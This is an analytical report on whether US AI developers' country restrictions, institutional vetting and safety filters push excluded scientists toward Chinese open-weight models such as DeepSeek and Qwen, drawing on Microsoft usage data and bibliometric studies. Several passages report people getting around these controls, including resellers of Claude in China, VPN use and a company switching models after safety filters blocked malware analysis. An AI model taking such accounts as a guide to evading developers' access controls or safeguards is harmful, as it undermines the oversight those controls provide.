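# Do access barriers push excluded researchers toward Chinese and unrestricted open-weight AI models?

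## Who is shut out, and what they can use instead

Scientists use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to search the literature, write code, analyse data and plan experiments. Three US developers make the best-known ones: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their leading models are closed, meaning that people can use them only through a service the developer controls or licenses. None of the three offers its service in every country, and OpenAI and Anthropic limit some of their models' biology capabilities to users they have vetted. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, publish capable models that anyone can download. A scientist who cannot use Claude may therefore turn to Qwen, where Anthropic's safeguards don't apply. But the same scientist might have chosen Qwen anyway, because it is free or works well in the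 local language. The question is how much of the shift toward Chinese models the barriers explain.

Zahra Jafarbeklou, a researcher in international law in Iran, tried to open a series of research tools from Tehran over ordinary home connections in December 2025, and described the results in *The Right to Science Under Siege* (2026). Gemini showed the message "Country not supported". NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about a user's own documents, returned a "403 Forbidden" error. Docker, which researchers use to package software so that it runs the same way on another machine, refused the connection. OpenAI's site could load, but new users must verify a phone number and OpenAI does not accept Iranian ones, so using a virtual private network to disguise the user's location did not solve the problem.

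Jafarbeklou describes students who fall back on outdated offline software or on unverified services that hide where a request comes from. The article never mentions DeepSeek or Qwen. Because it is a legal argument about sanctions, the omission is weak evidence of what Iranian scientists use, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who is denied access turns to Chinese models.

### Where each developer offers its service

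Supported-regions lists affect more people than any other access barrier. Each one gives the countries and territories where a developer permits use of its service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* cover their chatbots. Google's list covers AI Studio and the Gemini API, which programmers use to access its models. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) The table shows the main places missing from these lists, as of June 2026 for OpenAI and Google and April 2026 for Anthropic.

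| Place | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini API and AI Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, China, Cuba, Hong Kong, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia, Syria | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |

All three companies exclude a common set of places, of which China is by far the largest. Their lists otherwise differ, and Anthropic's is the strictest. It omits Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which each have more than 100 million people. A scientist in Addis Ababa who cannot open Claude can still open ChatGPT, so exclusion by one US developer does not by itself leave researchers with only Chinese models. Google invites people in unlisted places to try the Gemini API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform,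 but this does not help researchers in Tehran, where Jafarbeklou found Google Cloud closed as well.

To enforce its list, OpenAI may suspend accounts that connect from an unsupported country, and even paying customers may have trouble logging in while travelling in one, according to *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Anthropic requires users to be physically in a supported location and to have a phone number from one, according to its help page *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*.

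*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended Anthropic's ban to organisations anywhere in the world that companies from unsupported regions control, including any they own by more than 50 percent. A biologist in the Singapore laboratory of a Chinese drug company therefore cannot use Claude at work, although Singapore is on Anthropic's list of supported countries. Eligibility for Anthropic's free research credits depends on legal residence. Residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria cannot apply, nor can residents of Crimea or the self-declared republics of Donetsk and Luhansk. Ethiopia is not among these exclusions, so on paper an Ethiopian researcher could win credits for a service that Anthropic did not offer in Ethiopia as of April.

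### Law, home governments and payment

US law explains some of these decisions but not all. The United States maintains comprehensive sanctions on Iran, summarised in UC San Diego's *Overview of Selected U.S. Sanctions on Iran*. The US Treasury has also issued an exemption, General License D-2, meant to keep internet, educational and communication tools available to Iranians. Jafarbeklou argues that companies ignore the exemption because checking whether an Iranian student is a sanctioned party costs far more than the student would pay them. Jafarbeklou reads the licence as covering AI assistants, though a company's lawyers may read it more narrowly. Either way, the refusal in Tehran stems from US sanctions law, which the Treasury could clarify. Anthropic gives a different reason for its decision on China, which is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence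 services, so a clearer sanctions licence would not help scientists there.

Governments also block services in their own countries. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require the authorities to screen and register every AI service before the public can use it. The South China Morning Post reported that regulators punished several website operators in the first half of 2024 for offering unauthorised access to services such as ChatGPT. Jafarbeklou writes that a first internet blackout in Iran began on 8 January 2026 and that a later one had lasted more than 70 days by May. Foreign companies and the user's own government can both block parts of the same product. The Internet Society gives the example of Adobe, whose cloud services depend on at least 531 internet domains. At least 60 of them are unreachable from Iran because Amazon's cloud business applies US sanctions, Iran's own restrictions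 obstruct others, and some domains face both.

Network measurements can detect a government's block but not a company's refusal. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) covers 3,604 measurement events from 74 countries between 12 and 25 April 2026. The data came from OONI, a project whose volunteers test whether a site loads from inside a country. In China, every test of ChatGPT's address failed, while all 14 tests of Claude's address succeeded. But Anthropic does not permit use from China, and a scientist there who loaded the page would need a foreign phone number to get any further. The firm acknowledges that refusals by providers appear in its data as "accessible", though it also suggests that businesses could route requests from China to Claude, which Anthropic's terms prohibit.

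The sample for China is small, at 12 to 14 tests per blocked site, and Voidly makes a VPN, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The figures for Russia are even weaker evidence. Between 3.8 and 8.1 percent of tests there showed a fault, but Voidly puts the United States, Canada and Germany in the same "interference" category, which suggests that some of these faults were ordinary network trouble. Voidly had fewer than ten measurements each for DeepSeek's chatbot and for Hugging Face, a US site where developers post models for download, which is too few to show whether the alternatives are any easier to reach.

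Payment problems can shut out researchers even when no list or firewall does. OpenAI blocks customers who pay with a method from outside its supported countries. Iranian banks have no connection to SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers, and Jafarbeklou notes that this also prevents researchers from paying journal charges or conference fees. A free model removes the payment obstacle, even if the others remain.

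### Institutional checks and safety filters

A scientist in a supported country can still lack the right employer. OpenAI and Anthropic both run forms of trusted access, which gives verified users fuller answers in sensitive fields such as biology. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI sets out its conditions:

- verifiable identity, organisational affiliation, and authority to apply on behalf of the organisation or its users;
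- a biology research purpose that fits the institution's mission;
- an accurate and complete application;
- willingness to supply further documents before approval and throughout the access period.

The accompanying terms add obligations that are easier for a large institution to meet than a small one. OpenAI asks applicants to declare controls such as channels for reporting misconduct, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who monitors insider threats. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's liabilities if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. Government bodies are exempt from covering liabilities if the law forbids them to do so. A university with a compliance office can sign these terms, but a biologist who is between jobs, or who works from a community laboratory with no legal department, has nobody with the authority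 to apply.

OpenAI restricts access to its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, in a similar way. In June 2026 it opened a preview to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). But the Rosalind Academic Plan is for laboratories at US universities (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*), so a university group in Nairobi would need a business or enterprise agreement. Anthropic's free subscriptions for scientists go to laboratories led by a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit research institution (Anthropic, *Expanding support for scientists*).

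Under these rules, an excluded researcher is a working scientist who cannot use a model, or its fuller scientific help, because of their location or because they have no qualifying institution.

Unlike country restrictions, safety classifiers affect scientists everywhere. These automated filters block requests or answers that they classify as dangerous. Anthropic says its Claude Fable models block professional biology and drug-development queries because the knowledge could also be used to cause harm, and it limits biologists and chemists to its Opus models. It is setting up a separate programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models. Until that programme admits them, a professor at Harvard and a student in Lagos face the same filter. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction"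 for some researchers with beneficial aims. A biologist who leaves Claude over such a refusal is responding to an access barrier, but one that supporting more countries would not remove.

### Downloaded models and hosted ones

Excluded researchers have an alternative because Chinese developers release open-weight models. A language model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. If a model is open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware can download its weights and run it, whether or not the developer has published the training data and code. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes a wide range of Chinese companies that release such models, including Baidu, which had earlier kept its models closed.

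DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, and Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both permissive licences let anyone use, alter and redistribute the models, including for profit, on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. Neither restricts use by country or requires users to belong to an institution.

People often use "DeepSeek" to mean any of three arrangements. In the first, the user types into DeepSeek's own app or website. The model runs on the company's servers, and the company sees the questions, can add filters and can close the account. In the second, another firm downloads the weights and sells access to the model from its own computers, which may be in Virginia or Frankfurt. That firm's terms, payment methods and country rules apply, so an Iranian scientist could find a Chinese model just as unavailable as Claude. In the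 third, a laboratory runs the model on a machine it owns. Once the laboratory has the weights, no outside company sees the questions or can withdraw the model.

The same weights can also behave differently when researchers run them themselves than when a developer hosts them. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) compares seven US and Chinese models, some run by the researchers and others reached through the developers' APIs. Its conclusions cover only the behaviour that users meet, because a provider may add instructions or safety filters that customers cannot see. A test of DeepSeek's website therefore does not establish how a downloaded copy will respond.

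Running DeepSeek's R1 locally requires a server with many specialised chips, because its 671 billion parameters fill about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. DeepSeek also released much smaller versions, down to 1.5 billion parameters, which run on a laptop but give far worse answers. A poorly funded laboratory that "has DeepSeek" may have only one of these smaller versions.

### The excluded researcher's four options

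Researchers formally excluded from their preferred closed model, such as Claude, may still be using it through covert access, meaning use from a place or by a person the developer does not permit. In China, "transfer stations" resell access to Claude through GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, according to May 2026 research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited in TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. The US developer may close accounts used this way, and in June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned of data leaks and illegal data transfers through such services, as The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports. Anthropic said in 2025 that companies from restricted regions kept reaching its models, in some cases through subsidiaries abroad.

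A hosted alternative is the easiest replacement, since it needs only a browser and a provider willing to serve the user. The provider could be DeepSeek, a company that hosts DeepSeek's weights, or another US developer that serves more countries. Chinese services may not stay open on their current terms. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. China's commerce ministry drafted milder export controls in October 2026. AsiaOne reported that these would not restrict access through websites, apps and APIs, and would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases.

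Local models suit places with poor internet connections. In *La inteligencia artificial DeepSeek en la educación médica cubana*, a letter to a Cuban medical journal, the Cuban academic Santana González (2025) recommends that universities put downloadable versions of DeepSeek on their own servers and update them by USB stick or from centres with better connections. The letter doesn't report any laboratory that has done this. The first download is also not easy for everyone. Jafarbeklou found that foreign servers rejected Iranian requests for standard code libraries and for Docker's software packages, which people commonly use to set up a model.

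Some researchers end up with no model at all. CiberCuba's *A Thesis Without Light* (2026) follows a Cuban student writing a thesis on AI who can work only when electricity and internet are both available, for two or three hours at a time. Changing a list of supported regions would not fix the power outages. If a barrier turns away ten scientists and two take up Qwen, any account of the barrier's effects should include the eight who go without.

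### Diversion and its rivals

Diversion means that a user moves to another model because of an access barrier, rather than because of price, quality or language. A chemist in Tehran who uses DeepSeek counts as diverted only if the chemist would have used ChatGPT or Claude had they been available. The chemist's use of DeepSeek doesn't establish that, and news reports tend to omit the comparison. An AFP story in Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*, attributes growing interest in open models, especially Chinese ones, to US government restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's top systems, but growing interest doesn't show how many people switched.

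In the Cuban letter, Santana González recommends DeepSeek as a way around the US embargo, and also because it is free, uses little bandwidth, and can translate and summarise papers in Spanish. If Cuban medical schools followed this advice, the embargo would be one of four reasons for their choice. CiberCuba's *They are promoting artificial intelligence in Cuba* likewise attributes the limits on ChatGPT in Cuba to US companies' sanctions policies, weak infrastructure and the cost of a connection.

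Five rival explanations could produce the same shift without any diversion, and each would leave a somewhat different trace.

Price is the best-supported alternative explanation at the outset. TechRadar reports that US companies, which face no access barrier, are adopting DeepSeek mainly because it costs less. If price is the main cause, Chinese models should be used about as much in poor countries that OpenAI serves as in comparable countries that it does not. If language drives adoption, use should follow speakers of Chinese, Persian or Swahili across borders, whatever the access rules on either side. If performance drives it, use should jump everywhere at once when a strong model appears. Performance is a plausible cause, since Stanford HAI judged in December 2025 that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or passed their foreign rivals.

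Pre-installation means that a phone maker, software company or university has built the model into something people already use. Use of the model should then follow sales of the product, and many users will never have chosen a model. National policy works through institutions. OnCuba News describes a plan by the University of Camagüey to create an international AI research institute with other Cuban universities and Chinese ones. A scientist there might well work with Qwen because the Chinese partners do.

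If access barriers push researchers toward other models, usage should change when a developer cuts off access, or differ between a country where US services are unavailable and a similar neighbouring country. Even a clear difference would not show which barrier caused it. The cause is hardest to identify in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic refuse users, the government blocks ChatGPT and requires every AI service to register, and domestic models are cheap and fluent in Chinese. If OpenAI added China to its list of supported countries, the government's block and registration rule would remain, and most Chinese scientists would probably keep using their current models.

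## Market data from countries where US services are blocked

Microsoft publishes the widest comparison of AI use between countries, based on data from its own products. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), released in January, put DeepSeek's share of the AI market at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Its share stayed low in North America and Europe. The report describes DeepSeek's strongest markets as places "where U.S. services face restrictions or where foreign tech access is limited". It is reasonable to link DeepSeek's share to these limits, but the figures rest on estimates built on other estimates, and a high market share does not by itself mean that the limits pushed many people to DeepSeek.

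### How Microsoft makes its estimates

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab estimates national AI use mainly from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share diagnostic data, which shows when they visit AI sites (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). The lab takes the percentage of Windows users who visit AI services, multiplies it by a score for how common desktop computers and tablets are in the country, and scales the result up for phones. It assumes that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same way as web traffic. If the lab estimated that 10 percent of working-age people used AI on a computer and 20 percent on a phone, it would report 28 percent overall, after subtracting the 2 percent it expects to use both.

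Where few users share their data, the lab blends the national figure with the world average:

adjusted use = (a / A) × national figure + (1 − a / A) × world average

Here *a* is the share of users in the country who send data and *A* is the global average of that share. Suppose a country's users share data at half the average rate, and its observed AI use is 6 percent while the world average is 15 percent. The published estimate would be 10.5 percent. Countries with too little traffic even for this adjustment are assigned a regional average. Ethiopia and Eritrea share one with Burundi, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. Misra and colleagues also warn that their data is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, which are among the most important places for studying diversion.

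This method estimates the share of people who use any AI tool. Neither the technical paper nor the January report explains how Microsoft calculates DeepSeek's market share, or whether it is a share of users, visits or time. The lab tracks 19 tools, and according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), anyone who visits one of them at least once during the period counts as a user. The list includes DeepSeek, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen (the Qwen chatbot) and the Russian assistants Alice and GigaChat, but leaves out Doubao and Kimi, two popular Chinese chatbots. If DeepSeek's 89 percent share covers only those 19 tools, it overstates the company's position in China.

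### The ten countries with the highest shares

The Financial Times published Microsoft's ranking of the ten countries where DeepSeek's share was highest. *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026) puts that share at 18 percent in Ethiopia and 17 percent in Zimbabwe. The figures for Iran and Syria come from an Associated Press story on ClickOrlando, *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). The table shows the ranking alongside the developers' lists of supported regions and overall AI use, which comes from the web version of Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*.

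| Country | DeepSeek's market share | Working-age people using any AI tool | US developers that exclude the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 16.3% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Russia | 43% | 8.0% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Iran | 25% | 10.7% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Syria | 23% | 7.1% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
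| Turkmenistan | Between 18% and 23% | 5.6% | None |
| Ethiopia | 18% | 6.8% | Anthropic |
| Zimbabwe | 17% | 7.6% | None |
| Eritrea | 17% or less | 6.8% | Anthropic |

All three US developers exclude the six countries at the top. The only other places all three exclude are Hong Kong, Macau and North Korea, for which Microsoft publishes no estimates. So every fully excluded country in Microsoft's data ranks above every country where at least one of the developers permits use. The developers' lists are some months newer than the shares, but this is still the best evidence in the market data that exclusion matters.

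Exclusion by only some of the three developers has no such visible effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude Venezuela, which is not in the top ten, but Microsoft's estimate of overall AI use there is identical to those for Guyana and Suriname, so its data is probably thin. Anthropic also excludes Libya, which has its own estimate and is not in the top ten either. Turkmenistan and Zimbabwe are in the top ten although none of the three developers excludes them. Turkmenistan's government restricts the internet so heavily that OpenAI's permission may make little difference. Zimbabwe's place is harder to explain by access rules of any kind.

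DeepSeek's share is also about twice as high in Cuba as in Iran, though all three US developers block both countries. If Microsoft's market consists of the 19 tracked tools, tools other than DeepSeek hold three-quarters of Iran's market. None of the 19 is Iranian and more than half are American, so much of that remainder is probably covert access to US services. The true amount could be larger, because an Iranian who reaches ChatGPT through a server in Frankfurt may be counted as a German user, and Misra and colleagues describe no correction for this. In Russia, Alice and GigaChat compete for people who cannot open ChatGPT, so the block can divert users without moving them to a Chinese model.

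### A large share of a small market

A model's market share can rise without anyone switching to it. Suppose 30 of every 100 people in a country use ChatGPT and three use DeepSeek, so DeepSeek has 9 percent of the market. OpenAI then blocks the country, and 27 of the ChatGPT users stop using AI while the other three continue through a VPN. DeepSeek's share rises to 50 percent, although it still has three users.

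Something like this may have happened in the blocked markets, because few people there use AI. If DeepSeek's market share is a share of users, about 3.4 percent of working-age people in Russia, 3 percent in Cuba and 2.7 percent in Iran used it in late 2025. In the United States, where 28.3 percent of working-age people used AI, a 5 percent share would equal 1.4 percent of the working-age population, slightly more than the equivalent figure for Ethiopia.

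Comparisons with neighbouring countries suggest how many Russians go without AI because of the barriers. Kazakhstan, where US AI services are available, has a similar income per head to Russia, but its AI use was 13.7 percent, against Russia's 8 percent. The gap of 5.7 points is larger than the estimated use of DeepSeek in Russia. If Russia without the barriers would resemble Kazakhstan, more Russians have gone without AI than have taken up DeepSeek. But AI use in Ukraine, where US services are also available, was only 9 percent, and Microsoft's data on Russia is weak.

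AI use in Iran is 10.7 percent, close to the 11.2 percent in neighbouring Iraq, where the US developers permit use. Exclusion seems to have reduced Iran's overall AI use only slightly, either because Iranians found substitutes or because they got around the blocks. Cuba's 6.1 percent is far below the Dominican Republic's 22.7 percent, but power cuts and poor connections also lower Cuba's figure.

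Misra and colleagues found that after DeepSeek launched its model in January 2025, the share of working-age people in China who used AI more than doubled, from 8 to 20 percent on a three-month average. The US share stayed near 25 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic had already been unavailable in China for some time, so the new product caused the jump. The barrier may have left demand unmet, but people may also have simply wanted a free chatbot that was good at Chinese. The flat US share is weak evidence because Americans who switched from ChatGPT to DeepSeek would not have changed the total, and DeepSeek's app did briefly overtake ChatGPT in Apple's US store.

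### Newer editions

Microsoft has updated its estimates of overall AI use twice since January. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put worldwide use at 17.8 percent of the working-age population in the first quarter. According to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), the second-quarter edition, released on 21 September, put it at 18.8 percent, with 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South. The first-quarter report gives no DeepSeek shares and IT之家 mentions none, so January's country-level DeepSeek figures, now about a year old, appear to be the latest.

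The first-quarter report does show AI use growing quickly in some blocked markets. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 31 percent in Iran, 28 percent in Belarus and 25 percent in Russia, compared with about 18 percent worldwide. Microsoft does not break the growth down by tool, so it could come from DeepSeek, domestic assistants or more people reaching ChatGPT through VPNs. AI use grew faster in Thailand and Japan, where US services are available, than in any of these three countries, and Microsoft credits Asia's growth partly to better performance in local languages.

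### Africa, where most countries are open

Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions. Most African countries are on the supported-regions lists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI and Google serve nearly all of those that Anthropic leaves out. DeepSeek use can therefore be relatively high even where country restrictions are mostly absent.

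Ethiopia and Zimbabwe offer a small test of Anthropic's exclusions. Anthropic serves Zimbabwe but not Ethiopia, and DeepSeek's shares in the two countries are only a percentage point apart in the Financial Times figures. The Associated Press reported lower numbers from the same research. Its story, carried by AM 590 The Answer as *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, puts Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger all between 11 and 14 percent. Neither account explains the discrepancy. On either set of figures, the lack of Claude has made no visible difference to DeepSeek's share in Ethiopia, probably because ChatGPT remains available there.

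Microsoft gives price as one reason for DeepSeek's success. The chatbot is entirely free, and users do not need a credit card, which many Africans lack. But ChatGPT also has a free version, as Microsoft's report mentions when discussing South Korea. DeepSeek's advantage was that it did not reserve a better model for subscribers. That matters much more to a doctoral student who reaches the limits of free ChatGPT every afternoon than to someone who asks a few questions a week.

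Price alone would also predict high shares in poor countries outside Africa. Pakistan's income per head is about $1,365, close to Ethiopia's $1,272, and US services are available there. DeepSeek is free in both countries. Yet no South Asian country, including Pakistan, is among the ten with the highest shares, and Microsoft estimates that use is much higher in Africa than in any other region. Low income does not seem to fully explain the high shares.

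Huawei is the leading candidate for explaining DeepSeek's use in Africa. The Chinese telecoms company sells phones and network equipment across the continent, and Microsoft writes that Huawei and DeepSeek promoted the chatbot there through partnerships, outreach and integration with telecom services. An Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando reports that in many places DeepSeek's popularity correlated with its being a default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Desmarais, in *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, attributes the claim about phones to Microsoft's report, but the report's published text discusses promotion and telecom deals and does not mention default chatbots.

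A correlation between DeepSeek's market share and Huawei phones would be surprising in this data, because Microsoft observes mainly computers. It raises every AI tool's numbers by the same factor to allow for phones, but that factor cancels out when one tool's users are divided by the total. If Microsoft calculates market share from the same data, DeepSeek's share is its share on computers, and someone who uses DeepSeek only because it came with a Huawei phone would not appear in it. A correlation could still arise if people first use DeepSeek on a phone and later open it on a computer, or if Huawei sells most in countries with other close ties to Chinese firms. Microsoft has published no figures on Huawei's sales or telecom partnerships by country, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

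Bright Simons of IMANI, a think tank in Ghana, told the Financial Times that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to establish whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa. Simons agreed that cost pushes Africans toward open models, but the ones he named included Llama, from the US company Meta, and African efforts such as Masakhane and InkubaLM, as well as Chinese models. A tight budget can therefore lead people to open-weight models that are not Chinese.

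DeepSeek is also free in South Korea and Israel, but Microsoft found minimal use there and attributes this to established alternatives that already meet local needs. In South Korea the alternative was often ChatGPT, which improved greatly in Korean. On a benchmark built from the national university entrance exam, OpenAI's models went from a score of 16 with GPT-3.5 to 75 with GPT-4o and 100 with GPT-5. Both countries are also much richer than most of Africa, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of wealth. It does suggest that a free Chinese chatbot gains few users where people already have a US one that works well for them.

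### What developers choose when they can choose anything

Chatbot visits cover only part of the market. Programmers who build AI into their own software often buy access through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models through one account. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report that found seven of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. The ranking counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

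OpenRouter sells leading US models alongside Chinese ones, so a developer who chooses Qwen there could usually have chosen a US model instead. The likely reasons, according to Hall, are that developers can adapt open-weight models to their own needs and that US closed models are relatively expensive. Some of the customers may live in blocked markets, but the ranking Hall cites isn't broken down by country, and exclusion would have to account for a large share of the traffic to explain why Chinese models hold seven of the ten places.

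The ranking probably exaggerates Chinese models' lead in overall AI use. A company committed to Claude or ChatGPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and none of that use passes through OpenRouter. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because developers give them high-volume work. A program that summarises a million documents overnight can use more tokens than thousands of scientists asking one question each.

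Spending by US companies points the same way. *More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek topped a spending tracker's list of "trending" suppliers as firms looked for alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Microsoft DeepSeek* (Constantin, 2026), Microsoft was considering a DeepSeek model to lower the cost of Copilot Cowork, one of its AI products. Microsoft had banned its employees from using DeepSeek the year before, but it would run this model on its own computers, where DeepSeek would not see the data.

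Access barriers can still affect model choice in an open market. Hall describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in on its platform in the summer of 2026. It first tried commercial US models, but their safety restrictions blocked analysis of some of the malicious code, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model. These restrictions diverted an American company that no country list excluded. Such a switch would look the same in an OpenRouter ranking as one made to save money.

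### Who is missing from the figures

Microsoft has a commercial interest in how people read its data. It sells Copilot in competition with DeepSeek, and its president, Brad Smith, used the January findings to argue that Chinese subsidies were undercutting American firms and that development banks should help pay for data centres in Africa. That is no reason to think the company altered the numbers, but outsiders cannot check them against the underlying records. Desmarais points to an OECD survey of more than 14,000 people that fits poorly with Microsoft's picture of a widening gap between North and South. It found that young people in the Global South were taking up AI faster than those in the North. Younger users may rely more on phones, and Microsoft mostly infers phone use.

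Microsoft's estimates also omit local copies, which is a more serious problem for the question of open-weight models. The estimates rely on visits to named services such as DeepSeek's chatbot, so they miss laboratories that run downloaded weights and customers of other firms that host the models. The country shares therefore show how popular DeepSeek's own service is, but almost nothing about how many people use Chinese models in other ways.

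None of these sources separates scientists from the general public, and scientists may well behave differently. Microsoft counts a teenager in Minsk who asks DeepSeek for homework help the same way as a chemist who uses it every day. A Belarusian physicist with a collaborator in Warsaw might find it easier than most people to borrow access to Claude, and a colleague whose institute runs Qwen on a Linux server would not appear in Microsoft's data at all.

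## What scientific papers reveal about model choice

Scientific papers fill part of the gap in Microsoft's data, because their authors are scientists and usually state where they work. Papers provide two kinds of evidence of AI use. Language models overuse certain words, so an abstract with many of those words may have been written with a model's help. Authors also name the models they ran in their experiments. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, use this evidence to estimate AI use by country.

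Two studies address the question most directly. One searched preprints (papers posted online before peer review) for words typical of ChatGPT. It covered preprints up to August 2023, when China had no strong rival to ChatGPT. The other counted the models that researchers named between 2023 and June 2026, while Qwen and DeepSeek were becoming competitive.

### ChatGPT's vocabulary in early preprints

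OpenAI has never permitted the use of ChatGPT from China, Russia or Iran. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, tested whether scientists there used it anyway. They asked ChatGPT to polish existing abstracts, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the rewrites. The classifier seems to rely on words that early versions of ChatGPT used unusually often, such as "delve". In tests it correctly labelled 97 percent of abstracts from bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, and 94 percent from arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science.

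The classifier also flagged between 2 and 4.5 percent of abstracts posted before ChatGPT existed, and most of these were presumably false alarms. The rate was about the same for countries with and without access on bioRxiv, and higher for countries with access on arXiv. False alarms therefore cannot explain why countries without access later had higher rates.

A preprint counted as lacking access only if every author worked in a blocked country. More than 80 percent of these preprints came from China, and nearly all the rest came from Russia and Iran.

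Other chatbots could soon leave similar traces, so Bao and colleagues defined a "clean period" from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to early February 2023, when Google introduced its competitor Bard. The "full period" continues to August 2023. For each period, they used a regression to estimate how much more likely the classifier was to flag a preprint from a blocked country than one from elsewhere, after adjusting for subject and month.

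In the clean period, the classifier flagged ChatGPT use at rates that did not differ significantly between preprints from blocked countries and those from countries with access. The estimated difference was zero on bioRxiv and its medical sister site medRxiv. On arXiv, preprints from blocked countries were 2.1 percentage points less likely to be flagged, which could be chance. Over the full period, preprints from blocked countries were more likely to be flagged, by 7.9 points on bioRxiv and medRxiv and by 2.2 points on arXiv. By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT in 22.29 percent of preprints from China and 11.07 percent of those from countries with access.

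The clean period gives the purest measurement of ChatGPT use but tests the block's effect only weakly. It lasted about ten weeks, and scientists had probably written many of the preprints posted then before they tried a chatbot. If only 3 percent of abstracts showed ChatGPT's influence, a block that halved its use would lower the figure by 1.5 points, which is less than the bioRxiv margin of error of about 1.8 points either way.

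The full-period result is much stronger evidence that Chinese scientists used chatbots despite being excluded. They were probably not using a domestic one, because Baidu did not release Ernie Bot, the first major model legally open to the Chinese public, until 31 August 2023. Bao and colleagues add that ChatGPT drew over 90 percent of Google searches for the major language models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because China also blocks Google Search.

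The block may have reduced ChatGPT use even though use in China was high. Without it, perhaps 35 percent of Chinese preprints would have shown signs of ChatGPT instead of 22 percent. To check, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries whose scientists had similar reasons to want help with English, leaving out Singapore, the Philippines, India and Pakistan, where English is an official or teaching language. Use in the remaining blocked and unblocked countries again did not differ significantly in the clean period, and over the full period it was 2.2 percentage points higher in the blocked countries. Since China dominates the blocked group, this is mostly a comparison of China with its neighbours, and Chinese scientists may differ in other ways, such as the pressure to publish in English.

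### Language explains much of the gap

Later work supports the idea that scientists' need for English matters more than access rules. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) covers biomedical publications from 2021 to 2024. The estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8 to 19.3 percent in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7 to 17.1 percent in papers from English-speaking ones. The rise was larger in countries with lower English proficiency.

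By 2025, AI-assisted writing was about as common in papers from China as in those from its neighbours. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) puts the share at 85 percent for South Korea, 82 percent for China and 80 percent for Taiwan, against 28 percent for the United Kingdom. OpenAI serves South Korea and Taiwan but not China, so if exclusion still kept many Chinese scientists from using AI to write, China's share should be well below the other two. But DeepSeek was available to Chinese scientists by then, and these figures don't identify which models they used.

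The papers mention Russia mainly in passing. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), which reviews earlier studies, notes higher LLM use in China and Russia even though the tools were "notionally blocked" there.

### Resellers, and models that are not what they seem

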